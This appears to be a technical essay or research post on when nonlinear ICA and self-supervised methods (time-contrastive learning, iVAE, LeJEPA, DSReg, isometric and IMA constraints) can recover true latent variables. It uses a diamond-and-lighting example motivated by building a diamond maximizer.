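The four vectors in the last column are linearly independent for every z₁ and z₂, so the condition holds. The table is therefore a counterexample to Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner's remark that Gaussians with a changing mean and variance are too simple to satisfy the condition. Five kinds of room that differed only in average brightness would not satisfy it, because they would change only q₂′.

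### Time segments and the past

The variability condition fails if u changes only the mean or only the variance of each Gaussian latent, because u then produces n independent kinds of change instead of 2n. A weaker theorem still applies, and it covers an older method, time-contrastive learning.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) introduced this method in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. They cut a recording into time segments, let u be the segment number, and train a network to predict which segment each observation came from. The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The stretching factor cancels as before, and if the segments differ in n independent ways, the features are an invertible linear mixture of T(z₁), …, T(zₙ). The function T depends on how the latents' distributions change. If the latents are Gaussian and only their variances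 change, T(zᵢ) = zᵢ².

Linear ICA can then separate the squares, provided they are independent over the whole recording. But a room with two standard deviations more diamond than average has the same square as a room with two standard deviations less. We can recover the sign in principle, because the photographs for which z₁ = 0 form a boundary that divides all possible photographs into two halves, and we can call one half positive and the other negative. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very difficult in practice.

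The features learned by time-contrastive learning do not include a latent whose distribution is the same in every segment, because it does not help tell the segments apart. For example, they will not include the amount of diamond if its distribution stays the same throughout the recording.

In simulations with 20 latents, the method recovered T(z) reasonably well. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing function became more nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained the network on magnetic recordings of nine resting people's brains, cut into 12.5-second segments. They had to give each recording session its own final classifier, because a shared one mainly learned artefacts that differed between sessions. The learned features later distinguished sounds, images, touch and rest better than features from other methods. This is only indirect evidence of recovery, because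 nobody knows the brain's true latents.

*Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) introduces permutation-contrastive learning, in which u is the previous observation. The network learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from pairs taken at random times. Each latent must depend on its own past but not on the past of the others. The latents can all have the same distribution, and it need not change over time, but the dependence on the past must not be Gaussian. In a stationary Gaussian series, the past changes only the mean of the present value, so the latents can be recovered only up to a linear mixture. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that their framework covers both methods, and that u can also combine the time with the previous observation.

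### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replace the fixed prior of an ordinary variational autoencoder with one that depends on u:

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)), with j running from 1 to k.

This is called an exponential family. The k functions Tᵢⱼ determine the ways the distribution of zᵢ can change, and the weights λᵢⱼ(u) determine how far it changes in each way. Qᵢ is a fixed baseline, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a Gaussian whose mean m and variance v both change, k is 2, the functions are z and z², and the weights are m/v and −1/(2v).

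Training works as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, except that the encoder also receives u and the network learns the weights. The model allows noise in the observations and fewer latents than observed variables.

The theorem has a rank condition in place of the variability condition. There must be nk + 1 values of u for which the matrix with columns λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) is invertible. With k = 2, this again means five values for two latents and 21 for ten. With k = 1, it means three values for two latents and 11 for ten.

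Having enough contexts does not guarantee that the matrix is invertible, as a variant of an example in the paper's supplement shows. Suppose only the variances change, and 1/variance is u for diamond and u² for lighting. Going from u = 1 to u = 2 changes the pair by (1, 3), and going from u = 1 to u = 3 changes it by (2, 8). The determinant is 1·8 − 3·2 = 2, so the matrix is invertible. If 1/variance were u for both latents, the changes would be (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the determinant would be zero whatever values of u were used.

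The proof also subtracts log-densities at different values of u, after a first step that removes the noise. It shows that any two models that fit the data perfectly satisfy

T(z) = A T̃(ẑ) + c,

where z and T belong to one model, ẑ and T̃ belong to the other, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. If k is at least 2, mild smoothness conditions reduce this to element-wise identifiability. If k = 1, the same is true when T is neither increasing nor decreasing throughout, as with z².

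The important exception is Gaussian latents whose means alone change between contexts. If diamond and light both have variance 1 in every context, then glitter and contrast are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and only their means change. A model with glitter and contrast as its latents therefore fits the data as well as the true model does, however many contexts there are. So if jewellers' shops differ from warehouses only in their average amounts of diamond and light, the guarantee is only linear identifiability.

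Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with up to five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. With five latents, it reached a mean correlation coefficient above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the latents. They also claimed identifiability for discrete observations in the published paper, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case.

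### How side information fails

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that computing u from the observation itself, for example by labelling each photograph with its average brightness, does not make the latents identifiable. Suppose x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and we set u = x₁. At a fixed value of u, z₁ = u − z₂, so each latent determines the other and they are not conditionally independent. In the room, photographs of equal brightness with more diamond would tend to have less lamplight. A label computed from x adds no information, so if it could make the latents identifiable, it would contradict Darmois's result. The previous photograph is a legitimate choice of u because the current one does not determine it.

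Even genuine side information fails to identify the latents if they remain dependent at each value of u. If u is the type of shop, for example, jewellers with the most diamonds may also install the most lamps. The true latents then violate the assumption of independence given u, and a method that searches for independent coordinates may return false ones.

A classifier may also succeed without recovering the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues generated data in which the mean of one observed variable changed so much between segments that this variable alone distinguished them. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not recover the latents. The identifiable variational autoencoder did, because it has to model the whole distribution of the observations. With infinite data, the classifier would also have to learn the exact log-densities, so this failure does not contradict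 the theorem. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither generalized contrastive learning nor the identifiable variational autoencoder had finite-sample guarantees, so users had no guidance on how much data they needed.

Someone also has to supply the contexts, for example by dividing a recording into segments by hand. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) describes this as costly, inaccurate and often impossible, and instead infers the segments with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches over time.

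### Fewer contexts, or dependent latents

A scene with a thousand latents would need 2,001 suitably different contexts. Recent papers, including *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (2025) and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), still require 2n + 1 values, but other results need fewer under assumptions about the mixing function.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, use the fact that some latents do not affect some observed variables. For a group of k latents that affect one set of observed variables but not another, element-wise recovery requires 2k + 1 values of u. With fewer values, the group is recovered only as a block. Suppose a fixed camera shows a display case, whose pixels depend on both diamond and lighting, and a bare wall, whose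 pixels depend only on lighting. Diamond is then a group of one, and three values of u can be enough instead of five. If every latent affects every observed variable, the requirement is 2n + 1 again.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) needs only three contexts, however many latents there are. It assumes that the observed variables form a causal network without loops, in which each variable depends on its causes and on one latent of its own. The two light meters fit this description, because the second reads the lighting and the first reads the lighting plus the diamond. From a single context, we could not tell which meter the Darmois construction should start with.

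With three contexts, we can determine the order. For each meter, we take the derivative of the log-density with respect to its reading and compute how much this derivative differs between the first context and each of the other two. We then divide one difference by the other. The first meter's ratio depends only on diamond, so it is independent of the second meter's reading, while the second meter's ratio depends on both latents and is not independent of the first meter's reading, so we can identify which meter comes first. The theorem requires densities that are never zero, so the latents would have to be, say, Gaussian instead of uniform. It also requires their distributions to differ enough between contexts. Photographs do not fit this description, because pixels do not each have their own latent.

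With linear mixing, even conditional independence is not always necessary. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) recovers dependent latents from several domains if the latents' scales differ enough between domains. This still leaves ambiguities, including a separate unknown sign for each domain. That is worse for a diamond maximizer than a single unknown sign, because a coordinate that increases with diamond in one domain may decrease with it in another.

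### Side information about diamond and lighting

The time of day is easy to record, but it mainly changes the lighting in the room. The kind of building changes both latents, but shops with more diamonds may also have more lamps. The previous photograph gives information about lamps that people switch on and off. But if the amount of diamond never changes during the recording, its past determines it exactly, so it lacks the smooth conditional density that the theorems assume.

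Combining several kinds of side information is more promising. Suppose we know each building's insurance class, which is related to the amount of diamond, and the time of day, which is related to the lighting. Three classes and three times of day give nine contexts. If the mean and variance of diamond differ enough across the classes, and those of lighting differ enough across the times of day, the variability condition holds for these two latents. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) studies a similar arrangement, in which each latent has its own auxiliary variable and, once that variable is known, the other latents and auxiliary variables don't help predict the latent.

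This side information can also help us decide which recovered coordinate represents diamond. That coordinate's distribution should change with the insurance class but not with the time of day. But gold, safes and glass display cases would show the same pattern, so somebody would still have to tell these coordinates apart. Real photographs also depend on furniture, camera angle and many other latents, so full element-wise recovery would require side information that changes the distributions of those latents too.

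A diamond maximizer would also create rooms unlike any in its training data, with far more diamond than any insurance class covers. The theorems apply only to observations that can occur in the training contexts. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies the related question of when latent structure identified from observed attributes extends to attributes absent from training.

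## Learning from pairs of related observations

Permutation-contrastive learning uses the previous observation as an auxiliary variable, so it learns from pairs of consecutive observations. Much of self-supervised learning, which trains networks on tasks made from unlabelled data, uses similar pairs. The two members of a pair, called views, may be two frames of a video or two altered copies of one photograph. An encoder turns each view into a representation, and training brings the two representations closer together because most of what matters in a scene changes little between views.

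If this were the whole objective, the encoder could give every photograph the same representation. All pairs would agree perfectly, but the representation would contain no information about the room. To prevent this failure, known as collapse, training must also keep the representations of different scenes apart. Contrastive methods push apart the representations of unrelated photographs. Non-contrastive methods impose a condition on the representations as a whole, for example that every coordinate has unit variance and no two coordinates are correlated.

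Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, derive both forces from one objective. They choose a model P for the joint distribution of the two views' latents and train the encoder to maximize

E[log P(h(z), h(z′))] + H,

where z and z′ are the latents of the two views, and H is the entropy of the pair of representations, a measure of how widely they spread. If P makes nearby pairs likely, the first term brings the views together. The entropy falls without limit as the representations collapse, so the second term keeps them apart. The sum is greatest when the pairs of representations follow P exactly. Popular methods such as SimCLR (contrastive) and VICReg (non-contrastive) correspond to different choices of P and different estimates of the entropy. Both also reward mutual information between the views, but dropping this reward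 made no systematic difference in the experiments.

The Darmois construction can give single representations any chosen distribution, so matching that distribution does not show that the representations recover the latents. Pairs of related observations can help because the construction does not in general give pairs of representations the right joint distribution.

### Contrastive learning

In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved an early result of this kind. It requires the contrastive method's score for a pair to have the same form as the true distribution of one view's latents given the other's. In a simple case, the latents are spread evenly over a sphere, and the probability of z′ given z is proportional to exp(β z·z′), so nearby points are more likely. The method keeps its representations on a sphere too, and scores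 a pair by β h(z)·h(z′), where h(z) is the representation of the observation generated from z. With infinite data, the best scores reproduce the true distribution, so h(z)·h(z′) = z·z′ for every pair. Only orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) preserve all these products, so the encoder inverts the mixing function up to such a transformation.

The rotation remains undetermined because rotating both views together leaves z·z′ unchanged. Zheng and colleagues point out that contrastive results of this type separate individual latents only if the distribution of one view given the other lacks this symmetry. Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, would break the symmetry, but Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction does not.

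### LeJEPA and the Gaussian world

LeJEPA is a non-contrastive method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It belongs to the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which make predictions about representations instead of pixels. Klindt and colleagues study it in worlds that meet three conditions:

- The latents are independent, and each one changes independently of the others.
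- Both views have the same distribution.
- Each latent changes by a fixed rule plus noise, z′ᵢ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where the noise does not depend on zᵢ.

Their main theorem adds that every latent is a standard Gaussian and that the rule is linear:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, with 0 < ρ < 1 and η standard Gaussian noise.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the amount of diamond in a room is two standard deviations above average. In the next frame, the expected amount is 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the actual amount varies around that value with a standard deviation 0.44 times the original.

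LeJEPA minimizes the alignment loss, L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², while a second term pushes the distribution of h(z) towards a standard Gaussian. The theorem assumes that h(z) is exactly standard Gaussian. Each coordinate then has unit variance, so it contributes 2 minus twice its correlation between the two views to the loss. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the sum of these correlations. With N latents and N learned coordinates, the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this value only if h(z) = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q.

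The Gaussian requirement alone would not achieve this. One test case is a spiral map, which rotates each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. The map is far from linear, but it leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, so single photographs cannot rule it out. Pairs of photographs can, because the map can change the angle between two related views. For example, if the two views lie in the same direction from the origin at distances 1 and 1.2, the map rotates them by 180 and 216 degrees, so their representations end up 36 degrees apart.

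### Why only a rotation is optimal

The proof splits each learned coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. For a standard Gaussian z, the right building blocks are the Hermite polynomials:

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, …

They are uncorrelated with one another, and any function of z with mean zero and finite variance is a weighted sum of them. For the quadratic one, averaging over the noise gives

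E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

So z² − 1 keeps its shape from one view to the next but shrinks by a factor of ρ². The polynomial of degree d shrinks by ρᵈ. To see this for all degrees at once, we can use the function exp(tz − t²/2), whose expansion in powers of t has Heₖ(z)/k! as the coefficient of tᵏ. Replacing z with z′ and averaging over the noise gives

exp(tρz − t²/2 + t²(1 − ρ²)/2) = exp((ρt)z − (ρt)²/2),

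which is the same function with ρt in place of t. The coefficient of tᵏ has therefore gained a factor of ρᵏ.

With several latents, the building blocks are products of these polynomials, and their degrees add up. The product of diamond and lighting, z₁z₂, has degree 2 and a correlation of ρ² between views. Blocks that differ in any way are uncorrelated both within a view and across views. If a learned coordinate has a share w₁ of its variance in degree 1, w₂ in degree 2 and so on, its correlation between views is

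w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The shares add up to 1, so the correlation is a weighted average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, and equals ρ only if w₁ = 1. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9. If a tenth of the variance is cubic instead, the correlation falls to 0.883, and the coordinate's contribution to the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.234.

At the optimum, each coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of the latents, and its squared weights sum to 1. Since the coordinates are also uncorrelated, the weights form an orthogonal matrix. Glitter, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, has a correlation of ρ, as diamond does, so the loss does not favor either one.

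Hyvärinen and Morioka had already used contrastive training to obtain linear recovery from stationary Gaussian series. The new proof covers non-contrastive methods that require only unit variance and no correlation, and it doesn't assume that the encoder is smooth or even invertible.

### Latents that change at different speeds

The proof requires the latents to change at similar speeds. Suppose the lighting has a correlation of 0.99 between views and the amount of diamond only 0.9. The square of the lighting, suitably standardized, has a correlation of 0.99², or about 0.98, which is still higher than diamond's. An encoder with two coordinates therefore gets the lowest loss by learning the lighting and its square, and leaves diamond out. Because 0.99¹⁰ is still above 0.9, ten different functions of the lighting have higher correlations than diamond. Klindt and colleagues saw this kind of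 substitution in an experiment with unequal speeds. It can be avoided only if the correlation of the fastest-changing latent is greater than the square of the correlation of the slowest. A latent that the two views do not share has a correlation of zero, so at best this training recovers the shared part of the scene.

If every latent has a different speed, a version of slow feature analysis, an older method, recovers the latents one by one instead of up to a rotation. It extracts the slowest latent, removes all nonlinear functions of it, and repeats. But errors accumulate from one round to the next, and the method has worked only with about six latents or fewer.

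### Imperfect training

The same decomposition explains the earlier bound for imperfect training and extends it to coordinates with only approximately unit variance and zero correlation. δ is still the gap in the loss, but it is now measured from the lowest loss possible for a representation with the same total variance. The new quantity, ε, is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the coordinates' covariance matrix and those of the identity matrix.

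Moving one unit of variance from the linear part to a nonlinear part raises the loss by at least 2(ρ − ρ²). The nonlinear part therefore has a variance of at most D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). The linear part must then be close to a rotation, with an average squared error of at most (ε + D)². The linear and nonlinear parts are uncorrelated, so their squared errors add up:

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)² for some orthogonal Q.

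For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, setting ε = 0.01 barely changes the earlier figure of about 0.06, which is 3 per cent of the total variance of two latents. Raising ρ to 0.99 with the same δ and ε gives a bound of 0.77, because a linear coordinate is hard to tell from a curved one when the views are almost identical.

The bound limits only the average error, so it would allow a representation that is exact in 99 per cent of rooms and wrong by 2.4 standard deviations in the rest.

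### Latents that are not Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If every optimal representation with unit variance and no correlation is linear, in a world that meets the three conditions, then the latents are Gaussian. The proof works in continuous time. There, a function φ of one latent that keeps its shape while shrinking at a rate λ satisfies

K (pφ′)′ / p = −λφ,

where p is the latent's density and K depends on the size of the noise. For the latent itself to be such a function, we need φ(z) = z, so φ′ = 1 and the equation becomes K (log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives log p = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, which is a Gaussian density.

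For other distributions, the function of a latent that stays most correlated across a pair is still strictly increasing or decreasing, but curved. If all the latents have the same distribution and change in the same way, the optimal representation should be a rotation of these curved versions of the latents. Klindt and colleagues sketch this extension but leave a rigorous treatment to future work. Gaussian latents must also change linearly for the theorem to apply. For instance, flipping the sign of z whenever it lies between −1 and 1, before shrinking it and adding noise, keeps the distribution Gaussian but makes the change nonlinear, so the theorem does not apply.

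Gaussian latents are the case that works here, even though they are the case that fails in linear ICA. The two results are consistent because both leave a rotation of Gaussian latents undetermined. The converse also applies only to methods that fix the variances and correlations of the representation. In a second proof, for views that differ by very little noise, Klindt and colleagues show that if a smooth, invertible h must reproduce the latents' exact distribution, whatever that is, then the optimal h is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift, that leaves the distribution unchanged. For independent Laplace latents, this permits only changes of order and sign, which is better than in the Gaussian case. However, imposing this constraint requires knowing the distribution in advance.

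Learning a predictor is another way to handle non-Gaussian latents. In a theorem by Mikulasch and Zenke, the model predicts the next latents from the past ones, and the prediction errors are Gaussian with a fixed covariance, both in the true process and in the model. The prediction function can be nonlinear, and the latents can have any overall distribution. If the encoder is invertible on the data and the predictions cover the whole latent space, the optimal representation matches the true latents up to an invertible matrix and a constant. Roughly, this is because a nonlinear map from the true latents to the learned ones would make the errors around each prediction non-Gaussian.

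In a simulation with images of a dot that moved by nonlinear rules, this method recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.94, but it depends on a good entropy estimate. A common shortcut, which blocks the training signal through one of the two views, recovered the position only approximately, and training became harder with more latents.

### Experiments with LeJEPA

Klindt and colleagues tested their main theorem on up to 4,096 Gaussian latents, with ρ = 0.95. They mixed the latents with an invertible network and trained an encoder with the matching inverse architecture. The linear-probe R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latents, while a linear regression on the raw observations reached only 0.72 to 0.78. With 4,096 latents, the probe's R² fell to 0.66 because training used batches of 256 examples, too few to estimate the covariances of 4,096 coordinates. Batches of 1,024 restored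 it to 0.999. VICReg did as well as LeJEPA up to 2,048 latents. A contrastive method reached only 0.57 to 0.73 with 64 or more latents because its fixed similarity scale made the training signal vanish.

The matching architecture guarantees that the encoder can undo the mixing, so the experiment isolates the effect of the objective, but in an easy setting. The theorem also assumes that the encoder has one coordinate per latent. When there were eight latents and the encoder had fewer coordinates, R² was roughly the number of coordinates divided by eight. Nobody knows what determines which part of the latents such an encoder keeps.

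A harder test used 64-by-64-pixel images of a simulated arm with two joints, whose angles are the latents. With Gaussian angles and ρ = 0.99, the true angles explained 95 per cent of the variance in a convolutional encoder's representation (R² = 0.95). The researchers then took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets. Across the seven frame spacings they tried, the true angles explained at most 50 per cent of the variance. The linear-probe R², which measures how well the representation linearly predicts the angles, was higher. At a spacing of eight frames, it was 0.80 for one angle and 0.78 for the other.

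These trajectories break several assumptions. The angles are not Gaussian, the two joints move at different speeds, and the angles wrap around after a full turn. The evaluation images also showed Gaussian poses, which were less typical of the policy's data. So the drop fits the converse theorem but does not isolate the effect of non-Gaussian latents. Training data from an agent that pursues goals is still a concern, because the agent spends its time in a small and unusual part of the possible states. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk.

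The true latents of real photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could detect features that people had annotated, such as an unusual pose, from an encoder's representation. LeJEPA's average accuracy on nine such features was 68 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and it beat the other trained encoders on eight. This shows that some information about the features is linearly available in the representation, but not that the encoder has recovered the true latents.

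### Planning with rotated latents

A representation that is correct up to a rotation is enough for some kinds of planning. Suppose each action changes the latents, and a plan has a cost ℓ(z, a) at every step and a final cost. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with h(z) = Qz gives the same best plan and expected cost as planning with z if the costs are rotation-invariant, meaning that ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every orthogonal R, and likewise for the final cost. The theorem also assumes that the planner has the correct effects of actions in the learned coordinates.

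Taken literally, a rotation-invariant cost can depend on the state only through its distance from the origin. But the condition also covers reaching a goal state z\*, if the goal rotates together with the state. For example, we could show the encoder a photograph of the room as we want it and have the planner minimize the distance between the representations of the current room and the goal. We don't need to know the rotation Q, because ‖Qz − Qz\*‖ = ‖z − z\*‖. A cost that depends on only one latent, such as the amount of diamond, is not rotation-invariant.

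The planning experiment used the simulated arm, but it tested the geometry of the representation rather than control of the arm. For 30 pairs of start and goal images, the researchers drew a straight line between the two representations and looked up the nearest stored image at each step. With the encoder trained on Gaussian angles, the resulting paths were about as direct as straight lines between the true angles. The encoder trained on the policy's trajectories gave longer, curved paths.

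### From a rotation to individual latents

No test of the distribution of Gaussian latents can detect a rotation, so finding the individual latents requires other information. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published dependency-sparsity regularization (DSReg), a method that uses the set of observed variables each latent affects. They call this set the latent's footprint.

DSReg takes a representation that is already correct up to a rotation and looks for the further rotation that gives the latent variables the fewest effects on the observed variables. Suppose a fixed camera shows a display case and a bare wall, and each is one observed variable. Diamond and lighting have three effects in total, because diamond affects only the case while lighting affects both the case and the wall. Glitter and contrast have four, because each affects both. DSReg would therefore choose diamond and lighting.

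The theorem needs two assumptions besides linear recovery:

- **Structural Diversity:** no two latents have the same footprint. One footprint may contain another, as lighting's contains diamond's, which several earlier sparsity conditions ruled out.
- **No cancellation:** for each observed variable, no fixed weighted sum of its derivatives with respect to the latents that affect it is zero everywhere, unless all the weights are zero.

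The two light meters show why the second assumption matters. The first reads z₁ + z₂ and the second reads z₂, so diamond and lighting have three effects in total. Glitter and contrast also have three, because a change in contrast, (z₂ − z₁)/√2, shifts z₁ and z₂ by opposite amounts that cancel in the first meter. DSReg therefore does not favor either pair. In a photograph, such an exact cancellation is unlikely because the effect of extra lamplight on the case depends on how many diamonds reflect it. In tests that blended linear and nonlinear observations, recovery was already good when the nonlinear part had a weight of about 0.1.

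Under these assumptions, a coordinate that mixes several latents affects everything in their combined footprints. If a rotation contains mixed coordinates, we can replace each one with a different latent from its own mixture without increasing the number of effects. The number could stay the same only if each replacement's footprint contained the footprints of all the other latents in its mixture. The replacement with the smallest footprint can't meet this condition, because its mixture includes another latent, whose footprint would have to be either smaller, which is impossible, or identical, which Structural Diversity excludes. So the number of effects goes down, and only the true latents, up to order and sign, reach the minimum.

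In practice, DSReg estimates the effects by fitting many small linear regressions, each on a group of similar representations. It then chooses the rotation that minimizes the sum of the effects' absolute values, which is easier to optimize than the number of effects. The theorem applies only to minimizing the number, although the two performed similarly in tests. The method needs no labels or decoder, and it can use a pretrained encoder.

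Zheng and colleagues report these mean correlation coefficients for encoders trained on images:

| Images | Before DSReg | After DSReg |
|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured regions that vary in brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Eight objects, each moving in its own lane | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes | 0.640 | 0.921 |

In the first two tests, the linear-probe R² was about 0.92 before and after the rotation, since a rotation loses no information. The rotation did make single coordinates easier to use. When a handful of labelled examples were used to choose one coordinate per latent and set its scale, R² rose from below zero to about 0.9. Methods that used only the distribution of the representations, including linear ICA, left the latents mixed. In a synthetic test with 2,048 latents, DSReg reached about 0.82, starting from an exact rotation of the true latents instead of a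 trained encoder's output.

All the tests used simulated or rendered data, and the first two sets of images suit the method because each latent has its own part of the picture. A pixel belongs to a latent's footprint if the latent affects it in a non-negligible share of scenes. If two latents have identical footprints, DSReg recovers them only as a block. Photographs could easily produce identical footprints, although Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world might not. If diamonds can lie anywhere in the camera's view, for example, the amount of diamond affects each pixel in some scenes, and so does the lamp. Diamond and lighting then have the same footprint, so DSReg cannot tell diamond from glitter.

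## Restrictions on how latent variables produce the data

The alternative to side information and paired views is to use only single photographs and allow fewer mixing functions. Suppose g is the true mixing function and f maps the true latents of the room to false ones. The false model then produces the same photographs only if its mixing function is g∘f⁻¹, so a restriction that permits g but not g∘f⁻¹ excludes it. The class of permitted functions must contain the true mixing function and exclude every false model.

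If the data are a linear function of independent latents, the latents are identifiable when at most one of them is Gaussian. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, mention a modest identifiable extension in which each observed variable is a weighted sum of the latents passed through its own unknown, invertible nonlinear function. They and others have since looked for much larger classes of identifiable functions.

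Most of these restrictions concern the Jacobian of g, the matrix J of its partial derivatives. Column i of J lists how fast each pixel changes as latent i increases.

### Maps that preserve distances

A mixing function is a local isometry if, at every point, the columns of its Jacobian J have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that JᵀJ is the identity matrix. A small step in the latents then changes the photograph by an equal distance, whatever the step's direction and starting point. Rolling up a sheet of paper is a local isometry because it bends the sheet without changing distances measured along it.

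If two local isometries, g and ĝ, produce the same photographs, the map between their latents, h = ĝ⁻¹∘g, also preserves the length of every small step. The only smooth maps between regions of n-dimensional space that do this are rotations, reflections, shifts and combinations of these. This excludes the false latents that Locatello and colleagues constructed, which do not preserve lengths. In the earlier example, turning the lamp up from 0.5 to 0.7 moved the false latents from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.70, 0.90), a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.2.

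Linear ICA can then find the rotation under its usual conditions. Nelson and colleagues credit Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) as the first to combine isometric learning and ICA.

When there are only as many observed variables as latents, a mixing function that is a local isometry must be a rotation, reflection or shift, as Hyvärinen and colleagues prove. Assuming a local isometry then covers no cases that linear ICA doesn't already cover. This problem doesn't arise for photographs, which have far more pixels than latents.

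Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square that moves sideways across a black frame. Each small step turns a strip of pixels white on one side of the square and a strip black on the other. The strips are the same size wherever the square is, so the map from position to image is an isometry up to a constant factor. But if the square can also grow, the same step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the map is no longer an isometry.

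Diamonds in a display case would probably violate the condition too, because the tenth diamond may be half hidden behind the other nine and so change fewer pixels than the first. At best, we could measure the amount of diamond on a distorted scale on which every unit changes the photograph equally. The method would then recover the amount on that scale rather than in carats.

### Maps that preserve angles or volumes

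A conformal map preserves angles but not necessarily distances. At each point, the columns of its Jacobian are at right angles to each other and equally long, but their length can vary from point to point. The square that moves and grows meets this condition if we measure its size in suitable units.

Buchholz and colleagues prove that conformal mixing of three or more independent latents is identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale if at most one latent is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably smooth. They prove the same for two latents if both are bounded and their densities stay between two positive constants.

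They also prove that requiring the mixing function g to preserve volumes is not enough for identifiability. In the construction by Locatello and colleagues, if the true latents are uniform on a square, the false latents are uniform on the same square, so the map f from true to false latents preserves volumes (here, areas). If g preserves volumes, then so does g∘f⁻¹, the mixing function of the false model, and the restriction does not exclude that model.

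### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues still require the columns of the Jacobian to be orthogonal but let them have any lengths. They call this independent mechanism analysis (IMA), because each latent should affect the observations in its own way. At a cocktail party, for example, guests choose where to stand without coordinating the proportions in which their voices reach the microphones. The condition is also likely to hold approximately by chance when there are many observed variables, since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

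A wide photograph of the room comes close to meeting the condition. Suppose extra diamond brightens every pixel in the display case equally, and extra lamplight brightens every pixel in the photograph equally. If the case fills 1 per cent of the picture, the angle between the two columns is 84 degrees. In a close-up that shows only the case, the columns would be parallel.

With equally many latents and observed variables, the IMA contrast measures how far a model is from meeting the condition:

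C = E[Σᵢ log ‖∂g/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J|].

It is zero if the columns are at right angles almost everywhere, and positive otherwise. For two latents, it is the average of −log sin θ, where θ is the angle between the columns.

IMA excludes the Darmois construction whenever the observed variables are dependent. In a Darmois solution, x₁ depends only on y₁, x₂ only on y₁ and y₂, and so on. The last column of the Jacobian therefore has a single non-zero entry, in the last row. The other columns can be perpendicular to it, as IMA requires, only if their last entries are zero. Repeating this argument for each earlier column shows that the Jacobian must be diagonal. Each observed variable would then depend on a single yᵢ, and since the yᵢ are independent, the observed variables would be independent too.

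But some false solutions also have perpendicular columns. Suppose the latents are the horizontal and vertical position of a dot on a screen, and they are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The dot's distance from the centre and its direction are then also independent, and their effects on its position are perpendicular. Both descriptions therefore satisfy IMA.

Gresele and colleagues did not prove full identifiability. Buchholz and colleagues proved a local version: roughly, no gradual change that preserves the fit to the data and keeps the columns perpendicular can turn the true solution into a false one. They left open whether false solutions exist further from the true one.

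Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove element-wise identifiability under additional conditions. The mixing function must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The latents must either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or be bounded, with every combination of their values possible. In the second case, the latents can be dependent. For example, jewellers with more diamonds may have brighter lamps, as long as dim rooms full of diamonds and bright rooms with no diamonds also occur.

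A further condition applies to pairs of models in the class. At each point, the directions in which the two models' latents change the photograph differ by a rotation, which may vary from point to point. The condition is that wherever all the rotation's derivatives with respect to single latents are zero, its mixed derivatives are zero too. Because this involves two models, we could not check it by examining the true mixing function alone. It also rules out some false solutions by assumption.

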